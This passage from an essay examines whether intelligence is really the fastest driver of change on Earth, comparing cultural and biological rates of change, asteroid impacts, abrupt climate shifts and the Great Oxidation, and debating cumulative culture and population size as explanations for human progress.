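Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of a feature at the beginning and end of a period, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the length of the period in millions of years. One darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.72 in a million years. If the average arrowhead at a site widens from 20 to 22 millimetres in a century, the rate is ln(1.1) divided by 0.0001, or about 953 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, researchers can use it to compare how fast arrowheads, finches' beaks and longhouses change. Perreault ignored the sign, so shrinking counts the same as growing.

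In the raw data, artefacts changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and animals at 3,187. The fastest artefacts, iron and steel points from Saskatchewan, reached about 615,000 darwins, roughly twice the highest rate for any animal. However, comparing the averages directly is not fair, because measured rates fall as the period of measurement gets longer, for bodies and artefacts as much as for climate.

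Perreault therefore plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its time span and fitted one line to the artefacts and another to the animals. His statistical model accounted for some studies supplying many more rates than others. The artefact rates fell with time span to the power −0.60, and the animal rates to the power −0.79.

These exponents describe how much of the change lasts. A feature that changes steadily in one direction has the same rate of change over any period, as *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* illustrates, so its exponent is zero. If a feature only fluctuates around a fixed average, the exponent is close to −1. Artefacts and animals both fall between these extremes, with artefacts nearer to steady change. Over a period ten times as long, the total proportional change (measured in logarithms) is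 about 2.5 times as large for artefacts and 1.6 times as large for animals, and the gap between them widens with time.

| Period | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.9 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 years (extrapolated) | about 87 | about 10 | about 9 |

Over about a month, artefacts and animals both typically change in size by about 1 per cent. Over a thousand years, artefacts typically change by about 42 per cent and animals by about 6 per cent.

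The last row of the table extends Perreault's fitted lines to ten thousand years, the period that matters for premise 1. He doesn't report this figure, and it is less reliable than the other two because much of his collection consists of technologies, such as window glass and tobacco pipes, that haven't existed for that long.

Perreault also checked whether animals' short lives affected the result. When he calculated change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years and leaving out fossils, culture changed faster than biology over every period. Leaving fossils out of the main comparison also widened the gap.

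Perreault names two weaknesses in the data. The first is that some of the fastest short-term rates in animals may not reflect genetic change, since an animal can grow larger because it ate well. If so, the gap between culture and biology is wider over short periods than it looks, and grows less with time. The second is that when a new style of pot suddenly replaces an old one, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local potters changed their minds or newcomers replaced them. Perreault used only series from people who seemed to have stayed in one place, so he probably missed some of the fastest cultural changes.

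In Perreault's collection, artefacts ten times as old changed a little over half as fast, which fits the common impression that culture has sped up. But archaeologists can usually date recent objects more finely, so they measure recent change over shorter periods, and shorter periods give higher rates. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration.

Perreault measured only size, which is the chief limitation for the argument about intelligence. His method counts a spear point doubling in width, but not the far more important change when hunters replace the spear with the bow, because the spear series then ends and another begins. A pot may also get thicker for no useful reason, and Perreault didn't separate such aimless drift from useful changes because doing so is hard in both artefacts and animals. His ratio of 5.7 is therefore good evidence that objects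 change size faster than bodies, but it doesn't measure the rate of invention.

### Pop songs and moths

Perreault's artefacts were mostly old. In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues at Imperial College London published a comparison using modern culture. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes four collections:

- 17,094 songs from the American Hot 100 chart, 1960–2010
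- 2,210 models of car sold in the United States, 1950–2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840–1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960–2008

The researchers followed scores of traits in these collections, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the treatment of grief in novels. They compared the rates of change with those of well-studied animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Biologists had chosen these animals hoping to see them evolve within decades, so the comparison was with animals that evolve quickly. The cultural traits changed at about the same pace as most of the animals.

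Leroi's explanation is that people like what they know. After a few years without much guitar rock, a guitar band sounds fresh and others imitate it, until listeners tire of it again. Music changes a lot from year to year, but much of that change cancels out over fifty years.

The result seems to contradict Perreault's. According to Scientific American, Lambert and colleagues suggested that differences in method and choice of animals might explain the disagreement, and they accepted that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms.

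Perreault, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), replied that the study had addressed the wrong question. The animals in it have generations of about a year, so selection can act on moths 20 times in one human generation. He argued that measuring what culture does for humans requires comparing it with the evolution of a species that breeds as slowly as we do, and that songs changing as fast as moths evolve are changing far faster than such a species would.

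Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural objects in the study change faster than human biology. He defended the comparison with moths by arguing that songs also "breed" quickly, since musicians take about a year to hear a song, write another under its influence and release it. He also admitted that the data had a major gap, because his team had no suitable records for computers or mobile phones, which he expected to evolve very fast.

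Perreault's question is better for explaining how people settled both deserts and the Arctic without their bodies having to evolve first. But Premise 1 ranks intelligence against every other driver of change on Earth, so moths count as much as slow-breeding mammals. For that comparison, change should be measured in calendar time, and by that measure some animals change as fast as much of modern culture. Microbes might change even faster, since many go through several generations in a day, but neither study included them.

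A later study suggests that the pace of cultural change depends heavily on how people communicate. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games of Go that people played between 1600 and 2024. He measured how much the popularity of each first and second move changed from year to year. The pace rose after players began to meet online in the 1990s, peaked briefly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then slowed.

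Beheim's study also shows that fast change need not bring new ideas. The main burst of original openings came in the early 1930s, when a group of young professionals in Japan abandoned strategies that players had used for generations. Most of their experiments had disappeared by the 1990s. Players in the internet era switched between openings faster, but they mostly refined existing ones, and no major new family of openings emerged even after AlphaGo arrived. Beheim did not compare Go with any animal, and two opening moves are a small part of a long game. Still, researchers can use his records to distinguish how quickly people change what they do from how often they come up with something new, which they cannot do with a rate in darwins.

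### How long a new design takes

The most direct test of the design reading is to compare how long natural selection took to produce a complex organ with how long people took to produce a complex machine. The eye is the best-studied organ for this purpose. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated how long selection would take to turn a patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye with a focusing lens, if it always favoured sharper vision.

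Nilsson and Pelger divided the evolution of an eye into small improvements, in which a patch sinks into a pit, the opening narrows, and a lens forms. According to Stanford University, there are 1,829 steps of no more than 1 per cent each, which compound to a change of about 80 million-fold. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* explains that Nilsson and Pelger allowed only 0.005 per cent of change per generation in a length, a width or the density of a protein. At that rate the whole change takes about 364,000 generations, or 364,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year.

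This estimate was calculated, not observed. A later team built an online tool to test the model's assumptions, and the tool's early results support the estimate. But the team warns in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* that the model covers only the shape of the eye, not the nerves an animal also needs to use the image.

Real eyes seem to have taken longer to evolve. The fastest known case comes from chitons, armoured molluscs with small eyes in their shells. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) reports that chitons evolved eyes four separate times, and that in one genus simple eyespots appeared within 7 million years. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Unraveling the Mystery of Chiton Visual Systems*, the more complex shell eyes of two other groups arose between 150 and 100 million years ago and are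 perhaps the most recently evolved eyes with lenses.

The camera-like vertebrate eye took even longer to evolve. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* cites one timeline from about 600 to 500 million years ago, but supports a shorter one, from 560 to 520 million. Even one component of an eye could take tens of millions of years. *Insights into the 400 million-year-old eyes of giant sea scorpions* summarises work by Fleming and colleagues, who found that arthropods and their relatives took 35 to 71 million years to evolve vision with several opsins, the eye's light-sensitive proteins.

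Engineers have been much quicker than evolution. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and the Wright brothers flew a petrol-engined aeroplane in 1903. George Cayley had sketched a sound design, with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, in 1799, so it took about a century to get from there to a working aeroplane. The evolution of wings is harder to time than that of eyes. Bats were the last animals to evolve powered flight, and their oldest known skeletons, from about 52 million years ago, already have complete wings. These fossils show that bats could fly by then, but not how long their ancestors took to evolve flight.

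If the aeroplane took a century, people were about 3,500 times faster than the model eye, 70,000 times faster than the upper limit for the chiton's eyespots, and at least 400,000 times faster than the vertebrate eye. The first ratio matches Vinge's "thousands of times", and the other two exceed it. But the ratios are this large partly because the starting points differ. Cayley already had mathematics, metalworking and a written record of other people's failures, while Nilsson and Pelger's animal had only its patch of cells.

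The measurement of human change could start much earlier. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* lists 103 key innovations of the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, over 3.3 million years, an average of one about every 32,000 years. The list includes only what researchers consider important and can find evidence for, and the earliest toolmakers were not our species. The average also hides any speeding up. Even so, if the history of flight begins with the first stone tools, the aeroplane took about nine times as long as the model eye.

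Neither starting point is obviously right, because every design builds on earlier ones. A fair comparison would start with equally advanced materials on both sides, but nobody has a way to decide when a patch of cells is as far from an eye as a steam engine is from an aeroplane.

Natural selection also had no goal, so a lineage that saw well enough could stay as it was for millions of years. The model eye needed far less time than most real ones, which suggests that selection can work much faster than it usually does. Selection also works on millions of species at once, so life as a whole may produce new designs quickly even if a single lineage changes slowly, though nobody has counted how many new designs appear per century.

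For these reasons no single multiplier can express how much faster people change the world than evolution does, whether Perreault's 5.7, Vinge's thousands or Yudkowsky's guess of a thousandfold advantage for brains. A multiplier is meaningful only for a stated trait, period and organism. But in the last three centuries people have gone from the first practical steam engine to the aeroplane and the computer, and no lineage of animals is known to have produced organs of comparable complexity in so short a time. For most of the 3.3 million years before that, new kinds of tool appeared tens of thousands of years apart, even though toolmakers could already plan and teach one another.

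## Sudden natural events and changes in the cosmos

Asteroid impacts and exploding stars cause sudden change, whereas erosion, orbital cycles and natural selection mostly work slowly. The sudden events are therefore a stronger challenge to premise 1 on its peak-rate reading. Events far from the Earth also matter because some defenders claim more than premise 1 does. In the GOOD series by Anissimov and Mijic, for example, Mijic called intelligence "the most powerful force in the universe".

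### An asteroid impact

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 kilometres across struck what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico and made the Chicxulub crater. Much of the damage was immediate. *Timing and causes of forest fire at the K–Pg boundary* describes tree trunks in Baja California that charred at temperatures reaching more than 1,000 °C. They burned at most tens of minutes after the impact, before a tsunami swept them out to sea. In North Dakota, some 3,000 kilometres from the crater, a surge of water buried animals and falling debris within minutes to hours. *A seismically induced onshore surge deposit at the KPg boundary, North Dakota* attributes the surge to earthquake waves from the impact, which probably set a nearby body of water sloshing. *Life before impact in the Chicxulub area* reports that the crater contains a layer of broken and melted rock 104 metres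 thick, most of which the sea deposited as it rushed back in.

The climate took a little longer to change. In *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, Song, Kemp and colleagues (2021) attribute a short, sharp cooling to an "impact winter" that lasted between months and decades. They associate the extinction with about 5.2 °C of total cooling, some of it from a slower trend that began before the asteroid hit. More than three-quarters of marine animal species died out. Conservationists have documented about 900 extinctions since 1500, and the true number is certainly much higher, but still far below three-quarters of all species.

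People can also cause sudden events. The largest nuclear bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, released as much energy as about 50 million tonnes of TNT in a fraction of a second. Common estimates of the energy released by the Chicxulub impact are around two million times higher.

The impact also shows how badly long averages can mislead. On the million-year scale that Song and colleagues use, the climate cooled at between 10 and 100 °C per million years. The upper figure is only 0.01 °C per century, the same as the natural rate in the 170-fold comparison. Such averages would imply that the climate changed no faster when the asteroid hit than in the millennia before industrialization.

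### Abrupt warming in Greenland

Ice cores give a much more detailed record of the last ice age, which lasted from about 115,000 to 11,700 years ago. During that time, Greenland repeatedly warmed by 10 to 15 °C within a decade or two, according to *Volcanism-induced collapse and recovery of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. *Pollen from the Deep-Sea* gives a wider range of 7 to 16 °C within a few decades. Climate scientists link this warming to the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, which seem to have switched between a weak state and a strong one.

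Even on a cautious reading of these figures, a rise of 7 °C in 30 years, the warming was about 2.3 °C per decade. That is more than three times the Arctic's rate since 1979, which is roughly 0.7 °C per decade. The highest reading, 15 °C in ten years, is about 20 times the modern Arctic rate. Kemp and colleagues could only infer such bursts for much older warmings.

*North Atlantic warming during Dansgaard-Oeschger events synchronous with Antarctic warming* sorts seabed cores from the North Atlantic and Nordic seas into two groups, one with the same abrupt pattern as Greenland and one with a gradual pattern like that in Antarctic ice. The global average temperature must therefore have changed much less than the temperature in Greenland. After each abrupt warming, Greenland cooled slowly and then abruptly, and a full cycle usually took 500 to 2,000 years. These events show that nature has changed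 the climate of a region faster than people have, but they are not evidence that the planet as a whole ever warmed faster than it is warming now.

### The Moon, exploding stars and inflation

Most planetary scientists think the Moon formed about 4.5 billion years ago, when a body about the size of Mars hit the young Earth. In computer simulations, the collision takes hours. Some produce a Moon almost at once, while in others the debris takes months to a century to gather into one. Nobody can check these times directly, but we know the Moon has more than 60 million times the mass of everything people have built that is still in use.

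Stars much heavier than the Sun can change even faster. Once the centre of such a star has turned to iron, fusion there no longer releases the energy that holds it up. The centre, which is about the size of the Earth, then collapses to a few tens of kilometres across in less than a second. The collapse releases more than a hundred times the energy the Sun will give off in ten billion years, nearly all of it as neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter. In 1987, detectors on Earth caught about two dozen neutrinos within 13 seconds from a star that had collapsed in a small neighbouring galaxy.

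Cosmic inflation, if it happened, was the fastest change of all. Space would have expanded by a factor of at least 10^26, or about 86 doublings, in roughly 10^−32 seconds during the first instant of the universe. At its recent pace, human-made mass would need more than 1,700 years to double that many times. Many cosmologists accept inflation because it explains why the universe looks nearly the same in every direction, but they have no direct evidence for it and disagree about what caused it.

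The Chicxulub impact is enough to refute premise 1 if the premise is read as a claim about peak rates of change. A defender can fairly reply that the premise concerns changes to the Earth, so a distant supernova or the birth of the universe is irrelevant, but this reply doesn't exclude Chicxulub. It also doesn't support Mijic's claim, which is about the universe.

### Microbes that changed the air

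One slow natural change also rivals those made by intelligence. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, gave off oxygen as waste, and it began to build up in air that had contained almost none. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014) dates the start of this Great Oxidation to about 2.3 billion years ago and puts the oxygen level at the time at only a few per cent of today's.

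Even 2 per cent of today's oxygen would be about 4,200 parts per million of the air. People have raised carbon dioxide by about 150 parts per million, so the microbes changed the make-up of the air nearly 30 times as much in the first stage alone. Oxygen, which now makes up 21 per cent of the air, also produced the ozone layer and made large, active animals possible.

People have changed the air much faster, though. Geologists estimate that the first rise in oxygen took anywhere from about a million to around 200 million years. If it took ten million, oxygen rose by an average of 0.0004 parts per million a year. Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.5 parts per million a year, about 6,000 times as fast, although comparing such different time spans exaggerates the gap.

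Nobody can dismiss the Great Oxidation as a brief explosion. The oxygen accumulated, the change proved permanent, and its cause had no mind.

### Energy per gram

Chaisson has proposed a way to put stars, living things and societies on a single scale. His measure, energy rate density, is

Φ = P / m

where P is the energy that flows through a system each second and m is the system's mass. He gives it in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of these units equal one watt per kilogram. An adult brain, for example, uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.35 kilograms, which gives 15 watts per kilogram. For modern society, Chaisson divides the 19 trillion watts that people use by the total mass of their bodies.

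| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 900 | 0.09 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Modern society | 500,000 | 50 |
| Jumbo jet | 27,000,000 | 2,700 |

Chaisson treats the measure as a gauge of complexity because every organised system needs a flow of energy to keep it from running down. A star without fusion would collapse, and a person without food would die. Energy per gram can be calculated for anything, and in his data it tends to be higher in the kinds of system that appeared later in the universe's history. Total energy would be a poor gauge, since a star has far more than a flower, and so would the number of genes, since apples have about 57,000 and people about 22,300.

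Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, dispute that pattern for living things. They argue that Chaisson's figure for simple life is too low because he divided the energy of the world's photosynthesis by the mass of its plants, most of which is wood that uses hardly any energy. They compare this to dividing a bird's energy use by the mass of its nest. When they repeat the calculation for the ocean's drifting microscopic plants, which have no wood, they get about 10 watts per kilogram, the same as their figure for a human brain. Growing bacteria can reach several thousand watts per kilogram, far above Chaisson's value for society.

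Chaisson expects outliers and warns against comparing a resting animal with an active one. That is a fair answer for a galloping horse, which by his figures has the same energy rate density as modern society. Calling the ocean's microscopic plants outliers is less convincing, because they carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis.

Chaisson's value for society also depends on which mass is counted. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles, just as he would leave out the tunnels of an ant colony. Dividing the 19 trillion watts by the 1.1 trillion tonnes of things people have made would give about 170 ergs per second per gram, well below his figure for plants. There are arguments for either choice, but it is hard to justify leaving out the concrete in a city when the wood in a tree is counted.

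Even Chaisson's figures don't support premise 1. He says that some machines may be more complex than people, but he doesn't claim that energy rate density measures intelligence, and it doesn't measure the speed of change either. The human brain has needed roughly the same power for tens of thousands of years, while people went from chipping flint to designing aircraft. A collapsing star would also have a far higher value than any society. Chaisson deals with such cases by arguing that each kind of system has an optimal range of energy flow, and that too much destroys it. Makarieva and colleagues suspect that civilisation has a similar problem. They accept that it uses an unusual amount of energy per kilogram of human body, but they take this as a sign of instability rather than progress, because living things can't sustain such rates for long and fossil fuels will run out.

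### Whether the exclusions are fair

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that impacts and explosions are the wrong things to compare with intelligence because they are brief and have no direction, whereas people pursue goals and build on earlier work. Bostrom, for example, credits human brains with the "accumulation of technical, economic, and scientific advances" behind modern civilisation. The Chicxulub asteroid struck at 45 to 60 degrees to the horizontal, and *A steeply-inclined trajectory for the Chicxulub impact* explains that such an angle releases more climate-changing gas than a very shallow or nearly vertical one. But the asteroid struck at that angle by chance, and its impact did not make later asteroids more likely to do the same, whereas engineers who find a better angle for a turbine blade use it again.

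It is fair to exclude a rival to intelligence from the comparison for a reason that doesn't depend on the result, but brevity isn't a good reason. The Chicxulub impact was over quickly, but it ended the age of the dinosaurs and opened the way for large mammals, so it clearly counts as a driver of change. The human surge is brief too, and a geologist millions of years from now might have trouble distinguishing all of industrial history from a single event.

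Requiring change to accumulate is better justified. The argument from intelligence is meant to predict what happens next, so it matters whether a driver of change can continue and build on its own results. One asteroid impact doesn't make the next one larger. But this requirement doesn't exclude the Great Oxidation or natural selection.

Counting only deliberate changes would exclude both, but intelligence would then be almost certain to rank as the fastest cause of change, because there would be almost nothing to compare it with. This rule would also exclude much of the change that humans have caused. Nobody burned coal in order to warm the planet. Carbon dioxide is a waste product of industry, much as oxygen was a waste product of cyanobacteria, and most of the extinctions that people have caused were unintended.

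The design reading avoids this problem. It doesn't require a designer, so natural selection is a candidate and could have turned out to be the fastest source of designs. The reading's link to the feedback in premise 4 also gives an independent reason for using it. However, it reduces premise 1 to the claim that intelligence is the fastest known source of complex new designs, which is much narrower than the claim that intelligence is the fastest driver of every kind of change.

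### How far human influence extends

People have changed very little beyond the Earth. They have left footprints and equipment on the Moon and sent rovers to Mars. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened that orbit by about half an hour. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has travelled for 49 years and is about one light-day away. Radio broadcasts have travelled about a hundred light-years, but they are extremely faint at that distance, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

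Exploding stars affect things much farther away. Massive stars also made the iron and silicon that form most of the Earth, as Chaisson points out, including the iron we use in steel tools.

Anissimov and Mijic's series forecasts that intelligence will reach much further than it does now, when people use only about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. The forecast may come true, but using it as evidence for premise 1 would be circular, because premise 1 is supposed to help support such forecasts. Observations of other galaxies don't support the premise either, since astronomers have searched them for the waste heat of vast civilisations and found no convincing example.

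Whether intelligence is the most rapid driver of change therefore depends on which reading of the phrase one chooses:

| Reading | Does intelligence rank first? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | No | The Chicxulub impact burned forests within minutes and changed the global climate within months to decades. |
| Ten thousand years | On some measures | People have changed the living world more, but the end of the ice age changed temperature and sea level more. |
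| Design | Probably | People went from the steam engine to the computer in three centuries, and biologists know of no animal lineage that produced comparable organs so quickly. |
| Reach | No | Exploding stars affect whole galaxies, while people have changed almost nothing beyond the Earth. |

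## How much of the change was due to intelligence

Premise 2 is that intelligence caused the change people have made to the Earth. Nobody thinks an unintelligent species could have built a steam engine, but the timing of the change raises a doubt about the premise. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and nearly all the change in the inventory of land, concrete and carbon came in the last 10,000 years, or about 3 per cent of that time. Most of it came after 1800, in less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that time.

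### The timing problem

Fossils give no sign that people became much cleverer about 10,000 years ago, which would have explained the dates. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports that the oldest known members of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, already had brains within today's range of sizes. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds that the last long phase of brain growth in the human lineage ran from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, ending roughly when farming began.

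Human brains seem to have shrunk since the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from that period and reports a significant fall afterwards. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the fall at 100 to 150 millilitres, or about 10 per cent. Brain size is a poor guide to ability, so this doesn't show that people became less clever, but it doesn't support a sudden rise in intelligence either.

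A cause that stays the same can't by itself explain why something speeds up. So if change sped up while brain size stayed the same, either something other than intelligence changed, or intelligence changed in a way that brain size doesn't reflect.

The second possibility is worth considering because the skulls from Jebel Irhoud were long rather than round, so the shape of the brain, and perhaps the way it worked, changed later. *The acheulean handaxe* discusses the idea of a brain "upgrade", such as better working memory, but finds a problem with its timing. An upgrade about 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, but not why they then disappear for thousands of years and come back.

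Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) point out in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* that Neanderthal culture, like that of modern humans, seems to have sped up around 50,000 years ago. A lucky mutation in modern humans at about that time would not easily explain both changes, because Neanderthals were a separate species.

A genetic upgrade explains farming even less well. People had reached Australia and New Guinea by about 45,000 years ago and the Americas by perhaps 15,000 years ago. Farming later began independently in New Guinea, the Americas, China and the Near East. One genetic change could have led to all of these only if it happened before the groups separated. People would then have had the ability to farm for thousands of years before they did so, and in New Guinea for tens of thousands, and that delay would still need an explanation.

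### What people learn from one another

The leading alternative to intelligence as an explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that each generation learns from others and adds to, so that they exceed what one person could invent. This knowledge can grow while brains stay the same, as the dates seem to require.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) contrast this with an explanation defended by the psychologists Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. On that view, people could settle almost anywhere because they can reason about cause and effect and improvise solutions to new problems. Boyd and colleagues agree that people are probably better at this than chimpanzees, but they doubt that anyone is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic.

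They support this with the fate of stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. Boyd writes in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for centuries. They sewed layered clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, burned seal fat in stone lamps, and ambushed seals at their breathing holes. They had no springy wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler and strengthened them with a web of sinew. When the Norwegian Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his crew survived.

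Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test of intelligence against knowledge, because lead from the tinned food may have weakened the men, and 129 people are much harder to feed than a small Netsilik group. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a better comparison. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years afterwards the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these things but couldn't make them. They went without caribou, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew.

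The Polar Inuit were presumably as intelligent in 1850 as in 1810 or 1870. But they had lost a set of skills, and they did not reinvent them despite four decades of obvious need.

However, copying doesn't automatically make a population better off. Boyd and colleagues explain that if copying only saves the effort of learning, people who copy are free riders. They do well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have tested things for themselves. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and their information goes out of date when conditions change. In these models, copying spreads until it no longer has an advantage, and the population ends up no better adapted than if nobody copied. Copying helps the whole population only if people also create better information, for example by making small improvements to what they copy or by copying whoever is most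 successful.

The keel of the West Greenland kayak shows how this can happen. Hunters couldn't fire a gun from a kayak because the kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which didn't work. He then attached a wooden plate modelled on a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters who admired Reimer copied the plate badly, hid their versions below the waterline out of embarrassment, and discovered that these worked. Other hunters improved the keel over the next 50 years.

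Cumulative culture does not fully explain the timing. People had been learning from one another for hundreds of thousands of years before they farmed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning. Something must have held back the growth of knowledge, or sped it up later.

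### How many people there were to learn from

Population size may explain some of the change. A larger population has more potential inventors and is less likely to lose a skill when a few experts die. *On the antiquity of language* attributes the Neanderthals' simpler culture partly to their smaller population, which in Europe was only about a tenth that of the modern humans who replaced them.

Henrich built the best-known model of this effect in 2004 to explain an apparent loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In his model, each young person tries to copy the most skilled adult. Most do worse, but a few do as well or better. Suppose one learner in a hundred matches the adult. The chance that at least one learner succeeds is over 99 per cent in a group of 500, but 18 per cent in a group of 20. In a small population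 the best skill therefore tends to get worse from one generation to the next, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the historical evidence for it. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and if the model's learners do the same, population size no longer affects skill. The only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up were bone points, which they made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards they still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to produce, so it is unlikely that they gave up the points because they could no longer maintain difficult skills.

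Comparisons between living or recent societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and six found no effect of population size. One of the two exceptions, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool 40 farming and herding groups had, and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts. However, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

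Defenders of the population explanation replied that the critics had overlooked studies linking population size to rates of innovation. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) kept their position in *Reply to Henrich et al*, calling the Tasmanian effect a red herring. The evidence from Tasmania itself favors the critics.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. The seas that isolated Tasmania also cut the Americas off from Asia and separated Australia from its neighbours. Kremer assumed that more people produce more inventions. He also assumed that before industry, populations grew until food ran short, so a region with better technology would support more people per square kilometre. A region with more land could hold more people at the start, so it should have pulled ahead in technology and, by 1500, had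 a denser population as well as a larger one.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia and Europe | 84 | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 |

On Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the last inhabitants died out several thousand years after the sea surrounded them. The ranking by population density fits Kremer's prediction, except that Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia. His figure of 14 million people for the Americas is low compared with later estimates, but the ranking is the same if the true number was 55 million, or about 1.4 people per square kilometre.

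There are only five regions, however, and they differ in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, people reached the Americas late, and Eurasia had more wild animals and grasses suitable for farming. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of population size. It is better evidence against the idea that differences in individual intelligence determined the pace of change, since everyone in the table belonged to one species with the same sort of brain, yet the population densities differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Kremer also turned the idea into an equation for world population growth, which is a separate line of evidence.

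### How culture can jump without new brains

Archaeologists often find long periods of little change followed by a burst of new tools, and have tended to attribute the bursts to a change in climate or in people's brains. In *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016) built a model in which the bursts happen without either change.

Everyone in the model has the same small chance, p, of making a major invention in each time step. A major invention makes other tools possible, as the bow makes arrows and quivers useful, and people can combine it with what they already have. They also forget things. The chance of losing a tool in each time step is s/N, where N is the number of people and s is a fixed loss rate, so a larger population forgets less. Eventually the gains and losses balance, at

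major inventions = N² × p / s

combinations = N⁴ × p² × u / (2s²)

where u is the chance that a combination is useful. N appears squared in the first line because additional people help twice, once by inventing and once by remembering. If the population doubles, it ends up with four times as many major inventions and 16 times as many combinations.

So far the number of tools settles at a fixed level, but Kolodny and colleagues then let a few inventions change the conditions that determine that level. A better way of getting food might raise the population by 40 per cent, which almost doubles the number of major inventions the population can sustain. Writing might halve the rate at which inventions are lost, which doubles that number. After such an invention, the number of tools rises quickly to a new level and stays there until another such invention. In the model, a population that loses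 writing also slowly loses other inventions.

In two runs of the model with identical settings, culture grew in clear steps in the first and smoothly in the second, because the important inventions happened to come closer together in the second. A burst in the archaeological record is therefore weak evidence that people's brains had changed. But the model shows only that culture alone could have produced the bursts, and Kolodny and colleagues think culture, environment and genes probably all contributed. They also warn that some apparent bursts may just reflect gaps in the record.

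Richerson and colleagues argue that culture can grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. They describe models with two feedbacks that produce this. A larger population has more innovators, whose inventions feed a larger population. A larger stock of designs can also be combined in more ways, which makes further invention easier. Growth of this kind looks almost flat for a very long time and then rises steeply, without requiring any change in people's brains.

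This answers the timing problem better than anything else so far, because one process produces both the slow start and the late surge. But the models fit the historical curve only roughly, and a smooth curve that bends upwards is not hard to fit. Their forecasts are also less optimistic than forecasts of a singularity. In the more complex models that Richerson and colleagues describe, the most common stable outcome is human extinction.

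### A calmer climate and cheaper energy

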